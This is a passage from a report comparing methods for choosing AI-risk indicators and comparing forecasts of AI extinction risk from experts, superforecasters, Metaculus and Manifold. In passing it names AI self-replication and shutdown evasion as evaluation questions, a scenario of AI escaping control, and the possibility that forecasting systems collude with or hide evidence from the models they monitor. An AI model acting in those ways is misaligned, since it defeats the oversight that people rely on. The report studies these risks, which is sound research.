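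## Indicators chosen by other methods

Researchers have also looked for indicators by asking people who disagree what would settle their argument, working backwards from imagined futures, listing every question that seemed important, and identifying which AI abilities could do the most damage. These methods serve different purposes, so an event near the top of one list may be missing from another.

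### Questions that would settle an argument

Rosenberg and colleagues brought together 22 people in April and May 2023 for *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, the source of the earlier examples of Ume and Gus. Eleven were sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, who had put the chance of extinction from AI below 1% in the 2022 tournament. The other eleven were worried about AI and included safety researchers whom Open Philanthropy staff had recommended. The sceptics spent a median of 80 hours on the project, compared with 31 for the worried group.

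The two sides argued on an online forum. Every two weeks, each participant also had a video call with someone from the other side. The pair summarised each other's views and then looked for events by 2030 that would change their minds about the risk of existential catastrophe by 2100. Participants and researchers came up with about 250 ideas. The researchers turned the most promising into 33 questions, and participants spent about ten minutes on each. The researchers also chose four questions for a slower round, in which participants spent about an hour on each.

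For some of the 2030 questions, the table shows the median POM in each group and the share of disagreement that the answer would remove for the median pair of opponents. A negative share means the pair should expect to disagree more.

| Event by 2030 | Worried group: POM | Sceptics: POM | Disagreement removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluators find that AI can copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown | 1.35% | 0.90% | 5.35% |
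| Two major powers are at war for at least a year | 2.04% | 0.00% | 2.11% |
| The computing power needed for a leading result falls 100-fold within a month | 0.06% | 0.00% | 1.43% |
| The median superforecaster puts extinction risk from AI at 5% or more | 0.43% | 1.15% | 0.57% |
| Superforecasters are over 90% sure that technology able to cause extinction will exist by 2100 | 0.00% | 0.45% | 0.00% |
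| Experts agree on a theoretical solution to alignment | 1.51% | 0.01% | −1.95% |
| Three of five named alignment researchers halve their risk estimates | 2.43% | 0.00% | −10.33% |

These scores look low beside those from the conditional-trees study, partly because they are medians and not means.

The question about evaluators reduced disagreement the most for 49 of the 121 possible pairs, counting its quick and slow versions together. In the median pair, Blake, a sceptic, put the risk at 0.2%, and Yael, who was worried, put it at 22.9%. If evaluators found these abilities, Yael's estimate would rise to 30.5% and Blake's would barely change, so the gap would grow from 22.7 percentage points to about 30. If they didn't, Yael's estimate would fall to 19.4% and the gap would shrink to about 19 points. Yael gave the finding a 31.5% chance and Blake gave it 15%, which makes the compromise probability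 about 22%.

Rosenberg and colleagues report that the gap would shrink by 1.22 percentage points on average, to 21.48. They seem to have applied the 5.35% from the logarithmic VOD formula to the gap in percentage points. Weighting the two possible gaps directly gives 21.67, a reduction of about one point. Either way, most of the gap would remain. It would probably narrow because evaluators would find nothing and Yael would become a little less concerned.

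The question about alignment researchers shows how an answer can widen a disagreement. Riley put the risk at 30% and would halve that estimate if the researchers halved theirs, which Riley thought 20% likely. Claire put the risk at 0.0000001%, would not change that estimate if the researchers halved theirs, and thought there was a 1% chance they would. If Claire is right that they probably won't, Riley will probably end up at about 34%, further from Claire than before.

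### Where the disagreement lies

After eight weeks, the sceptics' median had moved from 0.10% to 0.12% and the worried group's from 25% to 20%. Three of the six worried participants who lowered their forecasts credited growing attention to AI risk among policymakers and the public, not anything the sceptics had said. Rosenberg, Karger and other colleagues published a journal version of the study as *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (2025). *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* also found little convergence. Only about 34% of the scholars surveyed about their own joint projects with opponents clearly reported that somebody's beliefs had changed.

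Both sides expected AI to become powerful but disagreed about what would follow. The median sceptic gave a 90% chance that by 2100 AI would outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant domains, and the median worried participant gave 88%. The worried group's median date for AI displacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, while the sceptics' was 2450. Their estimates of the chance of at least one very bad outcome from AI within the next thousand years were fairly close, at 40% for the worried group and 30% for the sceptics.

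Much of the dispute is therefore about speed, which helps explain why the 2030 questions did so little to settle it. A sceptic who expects the dangerous period to begin centuries from now can accept a lot of progress by 2030 without expecting a catastrophe by 2100. But timing cannot explain the whole dispute. The thousand-year figures also cover outcomes such as widespread misery, so the groups may have similar totals but fear different outcomes. The groups also remained far apart on whether AI would kill more than 60% of humanity before 2100, with medians of 32% and 1%, so the sceptics were not relying only on the difficulty of killing the last few survivors.

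The worried group also gave more weight to theoretical arguments with several steps, while the sceptics wanted to see dangerous behaviour in the real world. In the comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's summary, one reader suggested that the difference might come from the positions themselves, because anyone predicting a break with history needs a theory of why it will happen. Another replied that complicated arguments about the future are usually wrong, and that the worried group's failure to persuade people with good forecasting records is a strong sign that its argument is wrong too.

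For each group, the most informative question was whether people like them would change their minds. Rosenberg and colleagues think participants mostly treated such a change as a sign that convincing evidence had appeared. That is sensible, but it makes the question a poor early warning, because the superforecasters or alignment researchers would have to notice that evidence first.

The project leaves open whether short-run events could resolve the dispute. Nobody forecast combinations of answers, and several surprises together might have changed people's views much more than any one of them. There may also have been better questions that nobody thought of.

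### Working backwards from 2030

In spring 2023, Metaculus and the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on risks from advanced technology, held a two-day workshop with about 20 professional forecasters and subject experts. Aldred (2023), in *AI Risk & Policy Forecasts from Metaculus & FLI’s AI Pathways Workshop*, describes the four pictures of 2030 that the organisers prepared:

- **The Pause Perdures:** society has agreed to hold AI at roughly the level of GPT-5, through laws and social norms.
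- **Gatekeeper:** an international body controls one arguably superintelligent system and prevents anyone from building a rival.
- **Accelerando, Diminuendo:** competing companies' systems make more and more decisions, and the human population is falling without most people knowing.
- **Crash on Takeoff:** a company secretly uses AI to improve AI, loses control, and humanity is extinct.

The scenarios varied in how fast AI advanced, how many actors led the field, and whether companies and countries cooperated. Experts named developments that would push the world towards each scenario, and the group ranked these developments. For the top twenty or so, the organisers identified relevant government policies and agreements between companies, and wrote forecasting questions about them. On average, five or six people answered each question.

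This procedure favours events that help distinguish between imagined futures, regardless of how likely those futures are. *Crash on Takeoff* ends with everyone dead by 2030, yet the participants' median estimate of the chance that AI would kill even 10% of humanity by then was 2%.

The workshop's most useful addition was to ask what people would do after an alarming event. Participants put the chance of US limits on computing power by 2025 at 10%, but 30% if a "moderate" AI catastrophe happened first. A catastrophe counted as moderate if it led a senior official from one of the five permanent members of the UN Security Council to express concern publicly. This is a low bar, and participants put the chance of such a catastrophe by 2030 at 80%.

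A conditional forecast of extinction can depend heavily on how the forecaster expects governments to respond. Suppose a disaster shows that the risk of extinction is 20% without new limits and 10% with them. If the chance of limits is 30%, the overall risk is 17%. If governments are certain to impose them, it is 10%. Two forecasters can therefore agree about what the disaster shows and still give different conditional forecasts because they disagree about how likely governments are to act.

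This may help explain an odd result in Rosenberg and colleagues' project. They asked participants how their estimates would change if AI killed large and increasing numbers of people in two separate events by 2030. After about ten minutes' thought, the median estimate among worried participants was 37%, well above their starting estimate. In the hour-long version, the median was 17%, well below it. Individual answers ranged from 6% to 90%, so very few participants were close to the median, but more time may have led some to think about how governments would react.

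Workshop participants also estimated the effects of policies. They gave a 90% chance that language models would improve the software that lets them act as agents, a limited form of recursive self-improvement. They estimated that restrictions on models' access to their own programming interfaces would lower this to 67%, and that adding export controls on powerful models would lower it to 60%. Aldred concludes that anyone worried about this kind of self-improvement should consider pushing for the restrictions.

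The forecasts give less support to access restrictions on their own. Participants put the chance of restrictions by 2027 at 7%, and of both restrictions and export controls at 5%, so they expected the two to come together. If the medians can be combined, restrictions without export controls would lower the chance of self-improvement only to about 84%. Participants also evidently thought self-improvement would usually not cause a global catastrophe by 2030, since they put the chance of self-improvement at 90% and of a catastrophe at 2%. Preventing self-improvement might therefore do little to reduce the risk of catastrophe.

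Participants gave a 15% chance that the United States would require companies to report large training runs by 2026. That forecast soon looked too low, because President Biden ordered such reporting in October 2023, though President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

### Lists compiled by hand

Open Philanthropy commissioned *AI safety forecasting questions*, a long list that appeared on Sempere's website, to improve its models of AI progress. Each question has one to three stars for importance, and three-star questions also have a label for the kind of work they need, such as a forecasting tournament, a rough calculation, longer research or data collection.

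The questions range from the size of the largest training run to how long it will take AI to go from automating 15% of work to 60%. Some are included because they correspond to inputs in an existing model, and several concern specific parameters in Ajeya Cotra's forecast of when transformative AI will arrive. Such a question can be very useful for predicting AI progress without changing anyone's estimate of extinction risk. The stars reflect the compilers' judgement, and no forecaster tested them by estimating how much an answer would change their mind.

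Many important questions have no obvious source to settle them, such as how much the Chinese government will spend on training AI between 2024 and 2040. The list proposes a "resolution council" to look at the evidence and give its best estimate. Forecasters could then work on important but vague subjects, for which McCaslin and colleagues' question writers had to find precise substitutes, but they would have to predict the council's opinion. The list acknowledges that a council might know no more than the forecasters about how much extinction risk comes from the first training run at least ten times the size of GPT-4's.

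Another question is how likely the first model of that size is to spread unauthorised copies of itself. The answer depends on how much safety work and regulation there has been by then. Forecasters could assume a typical future, but each would imagine a different one. Averaging over all possible futures avoids this problem but is much harder.

*Where Would Good Forecasts Most Help AI Governance Efforts?* gives three criteria for its shorter list of questions. They should track outcomes people care about, be checkable fairly soon and have some hope of being worded precisely. The original plan was to ask whether AI companies would break their safety commitments, but many of these commitments were too vague. Anthropic, for example, had committed to making it "unlikely" that non-state attackers could steal its models, but gave no probability.

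One of the four remaining questions is whether US law will require independent tests before companies release some AI systems, and block the release of any system that crosses a danger threshold until it passes further audits. Rosenberg and colleagues had asked a simpler question about whether testing would be compulsory by 2030. The worried group gave this an 80% chance and the sceptics 10%, but the median participant in each group would not have changed their risk estimate either way. The answer would still matter a great deal to a company planning a release or a campaigner deciding where to spend money.

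### Capability thresholds

Companies and regulators need to know when to act, not just how to revise a forecast. Karnofsky (2024), in *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI*, starts from commitments of the form "if a model can do X, we must have safeguards Y in place", delaying the model if necessary. The capability X is the tripwire. Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic had already published thresholds of this kind but had not explained how they chose them.

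Karnofsky proposes five criteria. A tripwire should:

- correspond to a plausible way of causing harm
- call for safeguards that are difficult to put in place
- involve very large potential damage without those safeguards, such as a substantial chance of losses above $10 billion or a smaller but real chance of losses above $100 billion
- be specific enough to guide the design of a demanding test
- be an ability that models might gain fairly soon.

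The second criterion would make no sense in a search for informative questions. If a danger has a cheap fix, Karnofsky advises applying it as soon as the danger seems at all plausible, without waiting for a signal. He also allows for society's response. For example, AI that is good at fraud might cause less damage than it first appears, because early cases would lead banks to improve their defences.

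He arrives at six candidates. Two concern chemical and biological weapons, where AI could guide an amateur in building them or help a state with moderate resources build far more damaging ones. Two concern cyberattacks, where AI could help a similar state or find software flaws much faster. In the last two, AI could make mass persuasion much cheaper, and could automate or greatly speed up AI research.

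Each tripwire comes with a "limit eval", the hardest relevant test that someone could realistically run. For biological weapons, a model might have to guide an amateur through a harmless task as difficult as making the weapon. Such tests are expensive, but they help people design cheaper ones, such as an easier task that a model would have to master first. If the model fails the easier task, developers have reason to think it is still below the threshold.

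The method depends on threat analysis, and Karnofsky says that none of the analysis behind his candidates had yet been developed into an in-depth public report. He offers the list as a starting point and gives no probabilities, so a forecaster can't tell from it how much crossing each threshold should change an estimate of extinction risk.

Some similar events score poorly on POM, the measure used for forecasting questions. Rosenberg and colleagues asked about AI autonomously creating and deploying new AI software. This would have raised the median worried participant's estimate to 30%, but the worried group gave it only a 10% chance of happening by 2030. Its median POM was 0.40% in that group and 0.03% among sceptics. These low scores are not a good reason to drop the tripwire, which is worth having even if it will probably never be triggered.

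A trigger can also be based on spending rather than ability. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) suggests regulating companies once their annual spending on AI research or computing power passes some level. Spending is visible before a model exists, and rules for a whole company can cover risks such as employees sabotaging its safety systems. But spending mainly identifies which companies to watch, and a company can pass the threshold without having built anything dangerous.

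### Regulation triggered by forecasts

*Conditional Regulation of Frontier AI with Automated Insider Forecasts* (Abaluck, 2026) argues that tripwires may respond too late. By the time a test reveals a dangerous ability, the model may already have gained another that nobody was testing for. The abilities people measure may also be poor proxies for danger. Abaluck proposes acting on the forecast probability of disaster instead.

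A government agency or its contractor would run several AI forecasting systems with read-only access to each leading company's code, training runs and research notes. Each system would estimate the chance of specific disasters over the next one, three, six and twelve months if the company went ahead with its plans. A high enough probability would trigger oversight, most naturally a pause in the company's work. Work could resume once the forecast risk of resuming had fallen and stayed down for a set period.

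In one of Abaluck's examples, the condition is that OpenAI releases a future GPT-7 before June 2028 without stronger biological safeguards. The systems would forecast the chance that, by June 2029, an incident in which the model played a substantial part kills at least a million people. This question is as precise as the best ones from the conditional-trees study, but its condition is a decision the regulator could prevent.

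Hugging Face was breached a month after Abaluck's paper, and the harm came before the test result, which supports his point about lateness. Karnofsky's approach partly addresses this problem with easier tests, which can give warning before a model reaches the threshold but can't reveal a danger that nobody thought to test for.

There seems to be no detailed public reply to Abaluck yet, but he raises several difficulties himself. In his analysis, the best language models forecast about as well as the median member of the public and worse than superforecasters. The comparison is indirect, because the human forecasts date from July 2024 and the latest model forecasts from 2025–26. Inside information might close the gap with superforecasters, but he wants the systems tested first on more common events, such as model release dates and minor security incidents. He also raises the possibility that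 companies or their models might hide evidence, and that the forecasting systems might collude with the models they monitor.

Success at forecasting more common events may not carry over to disasters. The forecasts that matter most are also hard to score, because a high forecast of the risk from continuing the work may lead a regulator to stop it, and then nobody can find out whether the alarm was justified. Capability tests have the advantage that other people can at least repeat them.

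Choosing the threshold would be just as hard. Abaluck says a 10% chance of extinction within a year would clearly require immediate action, but leaves lower thresholds to later work. Rosenberg and colleagues' project illustrates the problem, although its forecasts were for catastrophe by 2100. The highest final forecast among the sceptics was 2%, and the lowest in the worried group was 2.4%. With a threshold between those figures, only the worried group's forecasts would have called for action, so the policy would have depended on which group was asked.

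Abaluck also accepts that regulators would ideally compare the risk under different policies. A forecast that assumes a company will carry on as planned can show that somebody should act, but not what they should do.

### What each method favours, and what recurs

| Method | What it favours | What it can easily miss |
|---|---|---|
| Conditional trees | A large expected change in an individual's estimate of extinction risk | Whether the answer would change a decision |
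| Adversarial collaboration | A large expected fall in the disagreement between two groups | Dangers that both groups expect equally |
| Scenario workshop | Influence over which imagined future arrives | How likely that future is |
| Hand-compiled lists | Importance in the compiler's judgement | How much the answer would change a forecast |
| Tripwires | High potential damage that only difficult safeguards can prevent | Dangers without a test |
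| Forecast triggers | A high chance of disaster if a company continues | Whether the forecasts are accurate for rare events |

Three kinds of event recur despite these differences. The first is AI escaping its developers' control, which appears as power-seeking in the conditional trees, as the evaluators' finding in the adversarial collaboration and as unauthorised copying in the long list. Abaluck also suggests signs of autonomous replication as a test for his forecasting systems. The second is technology that could kill on a huge scale, which appears in the question about cheap pathogens, the sceptics' question about lethal technology, two of Karnofsky's tripwires and Abaluck's example. The third is AI that speeds up its own development, which appears in the workshop, the tripwires, Abaluck's proposal and the question about sudden gains in efficiency.

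The methods share people, funding and ideas, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between independent methods would be. Open Philanthropy, which Karnofsky co-founded, funded the conditional-trees study, the adversarial collaboration and the long list. The sceptics in the adversarial collaboration read Karnofsky's essays on AI to prepare. Rosenberg and colleagues also considered ideas from the conditional-trees interviews, and both projects included almost the same question about developers shutting down a power-seeking system.

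Administrative disempowerment, the highest-rated 2030 question in the conditional-trees study, has no close counterpart among the tripwires or the leading questions from the adversarial collaboration. The nearest match is the *Accelerando, Diminuendo* scenario, in which people hand over decisions to AI until nobody understands what is going wrong. A capability test would probably not detect this, because the danger depends on both how much institutions rely on AI and what a model can do.

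## How expert, superforecaster and community forecasts compare

By January 2025, 44 people on Metaculus had forecast the study's ultimate question, whether AI will cause extinction by 2100. Their median estimate was 1.0% and their mean was 19.1%. If the mean gives everyone equal weight, half of them said 1% or less and the other half averaged at least 37%. Their median was much closer to the estimate from the study's superforecasters (0.25%) than to the one from its concerned experts (16.8%), but their mean was higher than both.

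### What makes forecasts comparable

Both of the study's figures are means, whereas Metaculus publishes a median that gives more weight to recent forecasts, according to its *FAQ*. When most people give a tiny probability and a few give a large one, the mean depends almost entirely on the few. A Manifold price instead depends on how much each trader stakes and who traded last, so one determined person can set it in a market with little trading.

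The size of the gap between experts and superforecasters depends as much on who is surveyed as on which average is used. McCaslin and colleagues surveyed superforecasters who put the risk below 1% and experts who put it above 1%, so some gap between the groups was certain. The experts' average was 67 times the superforecasters'. The 2022 tournament grouped people by expertise, not opinion. Its median expert forecast was 3% and its median superforecaster forecast was 0.38%, a ratio of about eight.

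Small differences in wording can make forecasts look like large disagreements. Metaculus' *If, before 2050, AI kills more than 1 million people* (2024) asks whether governments would respond inadequately to such a disaster. Its median forecast was 75% in December 2024, from 23 forecasters, and 80% by October 2025. The superforecasters gave the study's version 6%, but that version requires both the deaths and the failed response, while the Metaculus version takes the deaths as given. Someone who gives the deaths a 7.5% chance, and a failed response an 80% chance if they happen, would agree with both the 6% and the 80%.

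Forecasters also had different incentives. McCaslin and colleagues paid participants a fixed sum for completing the survey, whatever their answers. The 2022 tournament used "reciprocal scoring" for questions beyond 2030. As Rose Hadshar and the Forecasting Research Institute explain, participants gave their own forecasts and also predicted those of the other experts and superforecasters. They scored better the closer these predictions were to the actual forecasts.

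People who were better at predicting others' forecasts gave lower estimates of extinction risk from AI. Among the fifth of experts with the best reciprocal scores, the median estimate of that risk by 2100 was 0.24%, compared with 3% for all experts. Among the top fifth of superforecasters, it was 0.088%, compared with 0.38% for all superforecasters. Hadshar notes that this would favour the lower estimates if skill at predicting other people's opinions goes with skill at predicting the distant future, but nobody knows whether it does. The top fifth of experts was also only five people. Superforecasters and experts were equally good at predicting experts' forecasts, and superforecasters scored higher overall only because they were better at predicting other superforecasters, many of whom they may have known for years.

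### Conditional pairs, and bets that nobody can collect

Metaculus (2023) introduced conditional pairs with an example about search engines. The "parent" question was whether Microsoft's Bing would have more than 5% of the search market in March 2024. The "child" question was whether the market value of Alphabet, which owns Google, would fall below $1 trillion by 2025. Users put the chance of that fall at 56% if Bing passed 5% and 44% if it did not. Conditional pairs can show that people who agree about each event separately disagree about how the events are connected.

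Metaculus scores only the branch that happens. If Bing stays below 5%, every forecast about what would have followed its success goes unscored. Forecasters therefore have less incentive to think carefully about what would follow an improbable parent event. If someone gives administrative disempowerment an 8% chance, then by their own estimate there is a 92% chance that their forecast of extinction after it will never be scored. When extinction is the child event, even forecasts on the branch that happens can't be scored until 2100.

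A correct bet on extinction can never pay out, and the same problem affects bets on smaller disasters. Under a Manifold market that resolves only if AI kills at least a billion people, a commenter observed that very few people expect Manifold to exist afterwards. A commenter on Manifold's *Before 2030 AI causes death of more than 5% of humans* argued that in most cases where AI killed that many people, it would kill everyone, so the market covers only the narrower case in which half a billion people die "without disrupting Manifold settlement".

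Suppose the chance of such a disaster is 10%, and Manifold would survive to pay out in a fifth of those cases. "Yes" shares would pay in 2% of futures, "No" shares in 90%, and neither in the remaining 8%. A trader who cared only about winnings would price "Yes" at 2/92, or about 2.2%, despite believing that the risk was 10%. For outright extinction, the same trader would price "Yes" at zero, however likely they thought extinction was. Manifold's extinction markets trade well above zero, so winnings cannot explain their prices.

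One market is designed to get around this problem. In Manifold's *If humanity survives to 2100*, traders bet on what estimate of AI risk experts in 2100 will think people should have made in 2023. The market's creator promises to settle it with a poll of experts that year. A trader who is worried about AI can win if the experts decide that humanity was lucky to survive. The price was 38%, with 17 traders. But the experts will know that humanity survived, which may make the danger look smaller than it was. The market also depends on somebody holding the poll, and one commenter asked what should happen if the creator has died by then.

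### The figures side by side

The table gives the latest available figure for each group, except that the superforecasters' later average of 0.94% for extinction comes from the exercise with sixteen scenarios.

| Forecasters | Date | Number of people | Statistic | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **AI-caused extinction by 2100** | | | | |
| Tournament superforecasters | October 2022 | 88 | Median | 0.38% |
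| Tournament experts | October 2022 | 29 | Median | 3% |
| Study's superforecasters | July 2023 | 8 | Mean | 0.25% |
| Study's concerned experts | 2023 | 11 | Mean | 16.8% |
| Metaculus | October 2025 | 76 | Median | 2% |
| **Administrative disempowerment by 2030** | | | | |
| Study's superforecasters | July 2023 | 8 | Mean | 16% |
| Study's concerned experts | 2023 | 5 | Mean | 37% |
| Metaculus | January 2025 | 16 | Median | 7.9% |
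| Manifold | December 2025 | 5 | Price | 34% |
| **Power-seeking AI shut down by 2050** | | | | |
| Study's superforecasters | July 2023 | 8 | Geometric mean of odds | 38% |
| Study's concerned experts | 2023 | 5 | Mean | 54% |
| Metaculus | October 2024 | 12 | Median | 70% |
| Manifold | May 2025 | 8 | Price | 66% |

The Metaculus estimate for extinction doubled between January and October 2025, as the number of forecasters on lbiii's question grew from 44 to 76. The new forecasters may have been more worried than the earlier ones, so the rise does not show that anyone changed their mind.

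On administrative disempowerment, the study's superforecasters gave a forecast between those of Metaculus and Manifold. Metaculus showed a range of 3% to 23% around its median. The Manifold price was 34% in both March and December 2025, with the same five traders and a total volume of 65 units of play money. Manifold offers new users 1,000 units, so one newcomer who disagreed could easily have moved the price. It probably stayed the same because nobody was paying attention.

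The platforms' forecasts are much closer on power-seeking. Metaculus' *Before 2050, will an AI system be shut down due to exhibiting power-seeking behavior?* had a mean of 69.2%, almost the same as its median, so the choice of average hardly matters. Manifold's market of the same name had only eight traders but more than ten times the volume of the market on disempowerment. All these figures predate the July 2026 breach of Hugging Face, which may already satisfy the question's criteria.

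Manifold also has prices for extinction under different outcomes of the study's indicators. In May 2026 they were:

| Indicator | Extinction if it happens | Extinction if it does not |
|---|---|---|
| Administrative disempowerment by 2030 | 34% | 8% |
| Power-seeking AI shut down by 2050 | 45% | 13% |
| Deep learning revenue doubles every two years, 2023–2030 | 13% | 5% |

As in the study, the chances of extinction in these prices are higher if each event happens than if it doesn't. But the prices cannot all be right. The overall chance of extinction must be a weighted average of the two figures in each row, so it must be between 5% and 13% based on the revenue row and between 13% and 45% based on the power-seeking row. Both can be true only if the overall chance is exactly 13%, revenue is certain to keep doubling, and a power-seeking shutdown is impossible, but traders on the separate power-seeking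 market had put the chance of a shutdown at 66%.

The Manifold page had only two traders, which is why nobody had corrected the prices. They put the probability of extinction at 66% after an AI catastrophe with an insufficient response, but only 4% after one with a sufficient response, which is lower than any figure in the table. They may have thought that a disaster people handled well would leave the world safer than no disaster. With so few traders, the 4% may also be due to chance.

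### Agreeing on an event but not on its meaning

The study's two groups gave similar probabilities for some events but disagreed about how those events would affect extinction risk. The experts gave a machine a 60% chance of beating graduate students in a two-hour exam before 2040, close to the superforecasters' 53%. But the experts would have raised their estimate of extinction risk by a factor of 1.4 if it happened, while the superforecasters' average would not have moved. If a machine does beat the students by then, the two groups' forecasts of the event will have been about equally good, and their estimates of extinction risk will move further apart.

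The reverse happened with AI taking over executive jobs. The experts put the probability at 46% and the superforecasters at 21%, but the two groups would have changed their estimates by nearly the same factor (1.2 and 1.3).

A multiplier can also mislead readers about which group would change its estimate more. The superforecasters' average relative risk for deceptive AI was 3.2, which would raise an estimate of 0.25% to 0.8%. The experts' average was only 1.1, but it would raise an estimate of 16.8% to about 18.5%, which is about three times as large an increase in percentage points.

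Forecasters with good records disagree about the risk of extinction. The forum discussion *This 25% forecast is an order of magnitude different* contrasts an estimate by the forecasting group Samotsvety with a Metaculus figure of 2–2.5%. One reply pointed out that one member of the group had been about as accurate on Metaculus as the community's combined forecast, so poor forecasting by one side doesn't explain the gap.

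Large differences in probability do not always produce large differences in priorities. In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters thought a nuclear catastrophe by 2100 nearly twice as likely as an AI catastrophe (4% against 2.13%). But when asked how they would divide an extra $10,000, or the time of 100 new researchers, among the risks, both superforecasters and experts gave AI the largest share. When superforecasters divided $50 billion from scratch at the end of the tournament, they gave the most to nuclear risk. Hadshar suggests, based on this difference, that they saw AI as underfunded at the margin.

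### The 2026 survey of AI risk

The Forecasting Research Institute now asks a panel of 339 experts for forecasts every month (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, 2025). The panel, known as LEAP, is much broader than the group of concerned experts in the conditional-trees study. In LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025), 277 experts, 58 superforecasters and 1,022 members of the public took part. The experts included 63 computer scientists, 57 people working in industry, 60 economists and 97 research staff at policy think tanks.

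The ninth wave, which ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026, covered catastrophic risk. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives the results but no sample size. It defines a catastrophe as more than 10% of the people alive at the start of a five-year period dying by its end. The 2022 tournament used a similar definition.

The Institute asked for separate forecasts for two scenarios. In the slow scenario, AI in 2030 is only a capable assistant to human workers. In the rapid scenario, it matches or surpasses the best people at mental and physical tasks. The table compares the experts' median forecasts with those from 2022.

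| Chance of an AI-caused catastrophe | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| 2022 experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| 2026 experts, slow progress | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| 2026 experts, rapid progress | 1% | 5% | 10% |

The experts' estimates for 2050 and 2100 are five times as high if progress is rapid. The 2026 experts' forecast for 2100 is about the same as the 2022 superforecasters' if progress is slow, and close to the 2022 experts' if it is rapid. This could mean that the two groups in 2022 disagreed mostly about how fast AI would improve. The comparison is only suggestive, because the 2026 panel is made up mostly of different people, and its economists and policy researchers may be less worried about AI than the specialists in the tournament.

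Combining the two forecasts for each date into one requires a probability for each scenario. The Forecasting Research Institute had earlier asked forecasters what share of panellists would say, at the end of 2030, that progress had been slow, moderate or rapid, and it wrongly reported the answers as the probabilities of the scenarios. A forecaster could expect 30% of panellists to choose "rapid" simply because people will disagree about how to describe 2030, without giving the rapid scenario a 30% probability. The Institute corrected its report after readers objected, according to comments under its *Introducing LEAP*.

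The panel also forecast the chance of a catastrophe from any cause. The median expert put it at 15% by 2100 if AI advances rapidly, and attributed about two-thirds of that risk to AI. With slow progress, AI accounted for about 30% of the risk. Some respondents thought AI would become so involved in everything that a catastrophe without it was hard to imagine, while others thought the non-AI dangers were large and mostly separate from AI.

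Metaculus users gave a much higher figure on a similar question. Tamay (2018), in *By 2100, will the human population decrease by at least 10%*, asked about a fall of that size within any five years. The median of 398 forecasters was 35% in August 2025, with a range of 10% to 60%. This wording should produce a slightly lower figure, because births can offset some of the deaths. On a related question, 433 users gave a 27% chance that AI would be to blame if a global catastrophe happened. Multiplying the two gives about 9%, close to the 2026 experts' figure for rapid progress. The two groups may therefore roughly agree about AI and disagree more about other causes of catastrophe, although multiplying medians from separate questions gives only a rough answer.

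On smaller disasters, the superforecasters were slightly more pessimistic than the experts. The Institute asked about an AI-driven event before the end of 2050 that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage. The median superforecaster gave this a 70% chance, the median expert 62% and the median member of the public 35%. Respondents most often expected it to come from errors that AI introduced into critical infrastructure, or from cyberattacks. Superforecasters evidently expect AI to do serious harm, but they disagree with worried experts about whether the harm could grow large enough to threaten humanity.

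Both groups think that if such an event happens, there is a 25% chance it happens by 2031, which implies an overall chance of roughly 16% to 18% by then. In January 2025, the median forecast of 135 forecasters on the Metaculus question *Before 2032, will we see an event precipitated by AI malfunction* was 75%. That question requires twice as many deaths but only a hundredth of the damage, $1 billion, which is not much for a failure at a large company or bank.

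The word "catastrophic" covers an even wider range. In MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, 272 experts judged that 18 of 24 types of AI risk each had at least a 10% chance of catastrophic outcomes within five years. LEAP's median expert put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2030 at 1% even with rapid progress. The MIT survey includes risks such as discrimination and fraud, so its experts were clearly not all predicting the deaths of 800 million people.

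Some of LEAP's other forecasts could serve as indicators themselves. The median expert gave a roughly 25% chance that two of the eight largest democracies become authoritarian by 2040 if AI progress is rapid. This is close to one of the concerns behind administrative disempowerment, that governments might use AI to exclude people from public life. The forecast for cybercrime losses can be checked much sooner. The FBI reported nearly $21 billion of losses in 2025, and the median expert expected $25 billion in 2026 if progress is slow and $31 billion if it is rapid.

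Experts and superforecasters both gave a 50% chance that the United States, the United Kingdom or the European Union would restrict the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. On 12 June 2026, two days after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to two of Anthropic's models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The Institute decided that the suspension did not count, because Anthropic had already released both models.

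### Who has been more accurate so far

The 2022 tournament is the best direct comparison because superforecasters and experts answered the same questions at the same time. By mid-2025, the two groups were about equally accurate overall, but the experts did better on AI. The table, from the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*, shows the probability each group gave to what actually happened.

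| Result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU, the test of 57 subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY, a test of reading long passages | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups expected slower progress than there was, but the experts gave each of the four results two to four times the probability that the superforecasters did. The results are far from independent, because improvements in the same few language models explain most of them. If they amount to one surprise measured four times, they favour the experts' view of AI progress over the superforecasters' by only about three to one. If they were independent, multiplying the ratios would give about 65 to one.

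The experts' advantage on the AI questions may also come partly from a general tendency to expect fast technological change. Both groups overestimated progress in climate technology, and the experts overestimated it more. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, compared with forecasts of 0.32 million from superforecasters and 0.60 million from experts.

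Other results from the tournament should make both sides cautious. Individual forecasters did no better than simply assuming that nothing would change or that current trends would continue. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy much more than belonging to either group did. The Institute also found no significant correlation between how accurate people had been on the short-run questions and how likely they thought extinction was.

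The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* concludes that recent benchmark results suggest the median expert in the later panel is also substantially underestimating progress. The economists and policy researchers on the panel may have lowered the median forecast, but AI specialists in 2022 had underestimated progress too.

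### What faster progress implies for the risk estimates

A forecaster who was wrong about the speed of AI progress should reconsider any estimate of extinction risk that relied on it. A survey after the 2022 tournament gives an idea of how large the change should be. Participants estimated the chance of human extinction if AGI arrived by 2070, where AGI meant cheap AI systems that could fully replace human labour or that had an equally profound effect.

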